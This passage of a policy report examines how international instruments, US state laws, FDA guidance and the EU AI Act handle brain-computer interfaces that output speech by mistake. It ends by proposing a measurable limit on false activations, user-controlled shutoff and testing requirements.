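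The recommendation isn't legally binding, so a user whose BCI produces speech by mistake can't bring a claim under it. UNESCO's constitution required member states to submit it to their competent authorities within a year, by November 2026, but they don't have to turn it into law.

The European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies, which advises the European Commission, published a statement on 8 September 2026. In the Ethics Advice Mechanism's *Governing neuro-AI*, the group argues that regulators should look beyond individuals' data to the whole "neuro-AI infrastructure", which includes devices, models, cloud services, interfaces and business practices.

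This approach suits activation safeguards better than a definition of neural data does. A false activation may result from a detector's threshold, a language model's predictions or a send button that is too easy to press, and a rule about data sales affects none of these. The group also says regulation should be proportionate to both present and plausible future capabilities. Its statement is advisory and creates no duties for BCI makers.

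UN Secretary-General António Guterres addressed the narrower problem of neurotechnology in justice systems in a report dated 27 August 2026. Inside BCI's *UN Secretary-General recommends banning coercive use of neurotechnology in justice systems* (2026) says he wants states to prohibit compulsory uses such as brain-based lie detection and purported decoding of thoughts or memories. Global Issues' *Could your brain data be used against you?* (2026) adds that recordings from gaming or wellness devices could end up in court.

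Stored BCI output would be especially risky as evidence. A language model can turn stray brain activity into a fluent sentence, so a transcript might contain an apparent confession that the user never meant to make, or never thought. The report's recommendations don't bind governments. In research funded by the US National Institutes of Health, however, certificates of confidentiality generally prevent researchers from handing over identifiable data in legal proceedings without the participant's consent.

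| Instrument | Status in December 2026 | Medical trials | Decoded output | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chile's amendment | In force since 2021 | No exemption | Probably covered | Courts |
| Colorado | In force since 2024 | Mostly exempt | Only if used for identification | Attorney general, district attorneys |
| California | In force since 2025 | Mostly exempt | Probably covered | Privacy agency, attorney general |
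| Montana | In force since 2025 | Mostly exempt | Probably covered | Attorney general |
| Connecticut | In force since July 2026 | Mostly exempt | Probably covered | Attorney general |
| MIND Act | Bill | Within the study's scope | The FTC could study it | Nobody yet |
| UNESCO recommendation | Adopted, not binding | Covered | Covered by general principles | Nobody |
| European ethics statement | Advice | Covered | Covered as part of the system | Nobody |

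"Covered" in the fourth column means that rules on consent, storage or sharing may apply to decoded text, not that anyone has to prevent the decoder from producing it. If a user consented to recording and the decoder then spoke a private thought in front of a visitor, the company could still have complied with every state law in the table.

### What the FDA asks BCI makers to test

Device regulation is closer to the problem because it deals with how equipment performs. The FDA's May 2021 guidance on implanted BCIs covers devices that restore movement or sensation to people with paralysis or amputation, and it lists communication devices and computers among the equipment a BCI may control. The guidance therefore seems to cover speech BCIs, although most of it was plainly written with movement in mind.

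The guidance isn't binding, but a maker that wants to run a trial has good reason to follow it or explain why not. Several of its recommendations could lead a maker to look for false activations:

- The risk analysis should cover hazards from the user's perspective, list their causes and explain why the remaining risk is acceptable.
- If software controls a wheelchair, computer or prosthetic arm, the maker should account for software hazards, including those that come from updating the algorithm.
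- The maker should test the complete system as well as its parts, because new risks can arise when the parts interact.
- Trials should include realistic home use, since laboratory conditions may not show the same risks.

A maker could use this process to measure how often a decoder fires while the user reads, listens or sleeps, but the guidance doesn't define an idle test or set a limit on false activations. A maker could therefore list "unintended output" in the risk table and mention a confirmation button without giving an hourly rate of false activations.

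The FDA is far more precise about the hardware. For components labelled as sterile, it recommends a sterility assurance level of 10⁻⁶, which means no more than a one-in-a-million chance that an item isn't sterile. It also recommends testing how leads bend, whether casings leak and how much stray current escapes. These hazards can kill people, which justifies the detail. But the contrast also shows that the FDA is willing to recommend numbers when it has a settled way to measure a risk.

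The FDA asks makers to describe how their device turns on and off, but it doesn't recommend that the user be able to do this alone. A maker could meet the request by describing a switch on a computer across the room, which someone who can't move couldn't use.

#### When an unintended sentence counts as harm

Trial safety results should cover all adverse events, including those related to the equipment the BCI controls. If a false command drives a wheelchair into someone's leg, the injury clearly counts, but researchers might not record an embarrassing sentence produced in error as an adverse event.

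US trial rules offer another route, since they require sponsors to investigate and report unanticipated serious problems that relate to participants' "rights, safety, or welfare". Broadcasting a private thought could qualify. But if the consent form warns that this may happen, the sponsor could say the problem was anticipated. A good warning might therefore make a report less likely, which is a reason to count false activations routinely instead of relying on incident reports.

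The FDA's recommended entry criteria also affect the evidence. The agency suggests choosing participants who can communicate verbally or by typing, and considering whether to exclude people who rely on a ventilator or have damage to the primary motor cortex. Makers can justify different criteria, but if they don't, trials will leave out people like the Utrecht woman, who have the fewest other ways to report or correct a mistake.

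#### Systems that keep changing

Shryock (2026), in *FDA expands device compatibility for Paradromics' brain-computer interface*, reports that participants in Paradromics' trial can now connect personal laptops, tablets and phones without separate FDA approval for each one. This is very useful to participants, but a false click could reach apps that nobody considered during testing, so the connection itself may need a rule about which actions require confirmation.

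The FDA (2026) is also seeking comments on medical devices that use generative AI, including how to assess risk before approval and monitor devices afterwards. BCI makers could reasonably raise false activations in their comments. Speech decoders already use language models, and some keep retraining during home use, so test results from the time of approval may not hold for long.

Regulators can no longer treat these questions as applying only to experimental devices. *2026 marks critical turning point for BCI technology* (Chu, 2026) reports that China's regulator approved an implanted system from the company Neuracle for clinical use in March 2026, and calls the approval a world first.

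#### A stop button in European law

The European Union's AI Act comes closer to requiring an off switch. It classes an AI system as high-risk if the system is a medical device that needs outside assessment, or a safety component of one. Many implanted BCIs would probably qualify. People who oversee a high-risk system must be able to interrupt it with a "stop" button or something similar.

The Act doesn't require the overseer to be the patient, so a clinician or care partner might control the stop button while the user has no way to reach it. Makers must also declare the system's accuracy in its instructions, but a speech BCI company might choose word error rate, which doesn't measure what the system outputs when the user isn't trying to speak. These duties don't yet apply to AI in medical devices.

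*Neurotechnologies in the AI Act* examines how far the Act already covers concerns about neurotechnology, as part of the wider debate over whether new rights are needed. People who doubt that new rights are needed can cite the stop button, which came from a general law on AI and didn't require legislators to agree first on a definition of mental privacy.

### Are new rights necessary?

Critics of neurorights mostly accept that neurotechnology can cause harm, but they disagree that new human rights are the right response. The legal scholar Christoph Bublitz gave one of the fullest versions of this argument in *Novel Neurorights* (2022). He argued that the proposed rights are poorly defined, treat the brain as more special than it is, and risk weakening human rights by adding too many of them.

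International law already protects privacy and freedom of thought. The UN Human Rights Committee has said that nobody can be compelled to reveal their thoughts. That would seem to rule out forcing a prisoner to use a decoder, even without a new treaty.

Some official bodies have also been cautious. According to the Council of Europe, its 2021 round table with the OECD concluded that specific neurorights might be important in future but that it might be premature to develop them. Participants at EuroDIG, a European internet governance forum, had trouble defining neural data. The summary in *Neurotechnology and privacy* (EuroDIG, 2025) warns that "everything could potentially be called" neural data.

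The US state laws partly support this objection. The same recording can count as neural data in one state but not in another, depending on whether it came from the brain or the arm, or whether someone used it for identification.

Supporters reply that existing rights leave gaps. *Neurodireitos, agência humana e direito fundamental na Constituição brasileira* (López Valle, 2026) concludes that Brazil's constitutional protections for expression, conscience, belief and privacy don't cover cognitive activity well enough, and that neurorights should become a new fundamental right.

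Freedom of thought leaves a gap for false activations. It protects most strongly against someone who forces a person to reveal a thought, but a faulty decoder doesn't force anyone. The user consented to surgery and may have turned the device on. A right to mental privacy could make it clearer that this consent doesn't extend to every thought the decoder can detect.

Courts could provide the same protection as new neurorights by interpreting ordinary privacy rights more broadly. The Emotiv case leaves open whether new rights are needed. Supporters can point out that Chile had a new constitutional protection when Girardi won. Critics can say that the company kept and shared personal data without specific consent, which ordinary privacy law could have dealt with.

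Muñoz proposes regulating neural data according to how people use it rather than where it comes from. A private sentence can be just as damaging whether someone obtained it from an implant, a phone or a diary. A rule based on use would also avoid burdening neuroscientists whose recordings reveal very little.

This is persuasive for research and commercial reuse, but it works less well for long-term storage, because waiting for a harmful use may mean acting too late. It also doesn't prevent the first false activation, so users need design requirements too, which either side of the neurorights debate could support.

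### What a testable duty would have to specify

A workable legal duty for BCIs would need a measurable limit. A requirement to "respect mental privacy" is too vague to test, and no detector could always meet a requirement to "produce only intended output".

For example, a regulator might require that the system release no more than one unintended output per 100 hours of idle use at home. The Utrecht woman and her caregivers found about this rate acceptable for night calls. The regulator would have to settle several details before anyone could test the requirement.

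A word that appears briefly on the user's own screen is a less serious output than a spoken sentence, a sent email or a wheelchair movement, so each probably needs its own limit. The duty should also cover private text that the software stores without showing anyone.

The idle hours used to test a decoder should include reading, listening to conversation, silent verbal thought and, if the system stays on at night, sleep, because an hour of staring at a wall is an easy test. The maker should report results for each activity separately, so that many quiet hours don't hide a decoder that misfires whenever someone else speaks.

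Researchers could judge what users intended to communicate by using the users' own ratings and by scheduling periods when users agree not to communicate. Regulators would also need a rule for uncertain cases, particularly for people who can't answer reliably.

**How much evidence is enough.** Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below one per 100 hours takes about 300 idle hours with no errors. That sounds strict but fair. In fact, it would fail many good devices, because a decoder can easily be better than the limit and still make one mistake in 300 hours. Allowing a few errors in a longer test is fairer:

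| Errors allowed | Idle hours needed | Chance of passing if the true rate is half the limit | Chance of passing if it is one-tenth of the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | 22% | 74% |
| 3 | 775 | 46% | 99% |
| 10 | 1,696 | 77% | Over 99% |

(These figures assume that errors are independent and happen at a steady rate.)

T15 used his system for about 9.5 hours a day and was trying to speak for roughly 15% of that time. At that rate, he would accumulate 300 idle hours in just over five weeks and 1,696 in about seven months. Several users could collect the hours faster, but the regulator should still see each person's result, because an average could look good even if the device were unusable for one of them.

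The duty also needs a minimum detection rate, measured with the same settings and over the same period, to limit how many real attempts the decoder may miss. Otherwise a maker could pass by setting the threshold so high that tired users can't speak.

Updating the decoder, language model or microphone setting could change both error rates. Repeating a seven-month test after every update would be unrealistic, especially for a system that retrains daily. A regulator could require a short test on stored idle recordings before release, followed by continued counting of errors at home. The recordings would have to include difficult conditions and come from people who had agreed to this use.

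The duty should require that users be able to turn off decoding without help, using a signal that doesn't depend on the decoder working properly. It should also set a maximum time for decoding to stop and require a clear sign that it has stopped. For users who have no other reliable signal, the maker would have to agree with them in advance on another arrangement, such as automatic pauses or a trusted person who can turn decoding off.

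The FDA is the obvious choice to check test results for implants in the US. It could make testing a condition of approving a particular device, or set binding requirements for a whole type of device. The FTC could then act against a company that misrepresented its error rate or misused the recordings.

Companies will still be hard to compare unless they count in the same way. *Clinical safety assessment of implanted brain-computer interfaces* describes this problem in safety studies of implanted BCIs, which are small, sometimes include the same participants and measure exposure differently. The review proposes a small common dataset, plus extra measures for particular types of implant. Idle hours, false activations and missed activations would fit well in that dataset.
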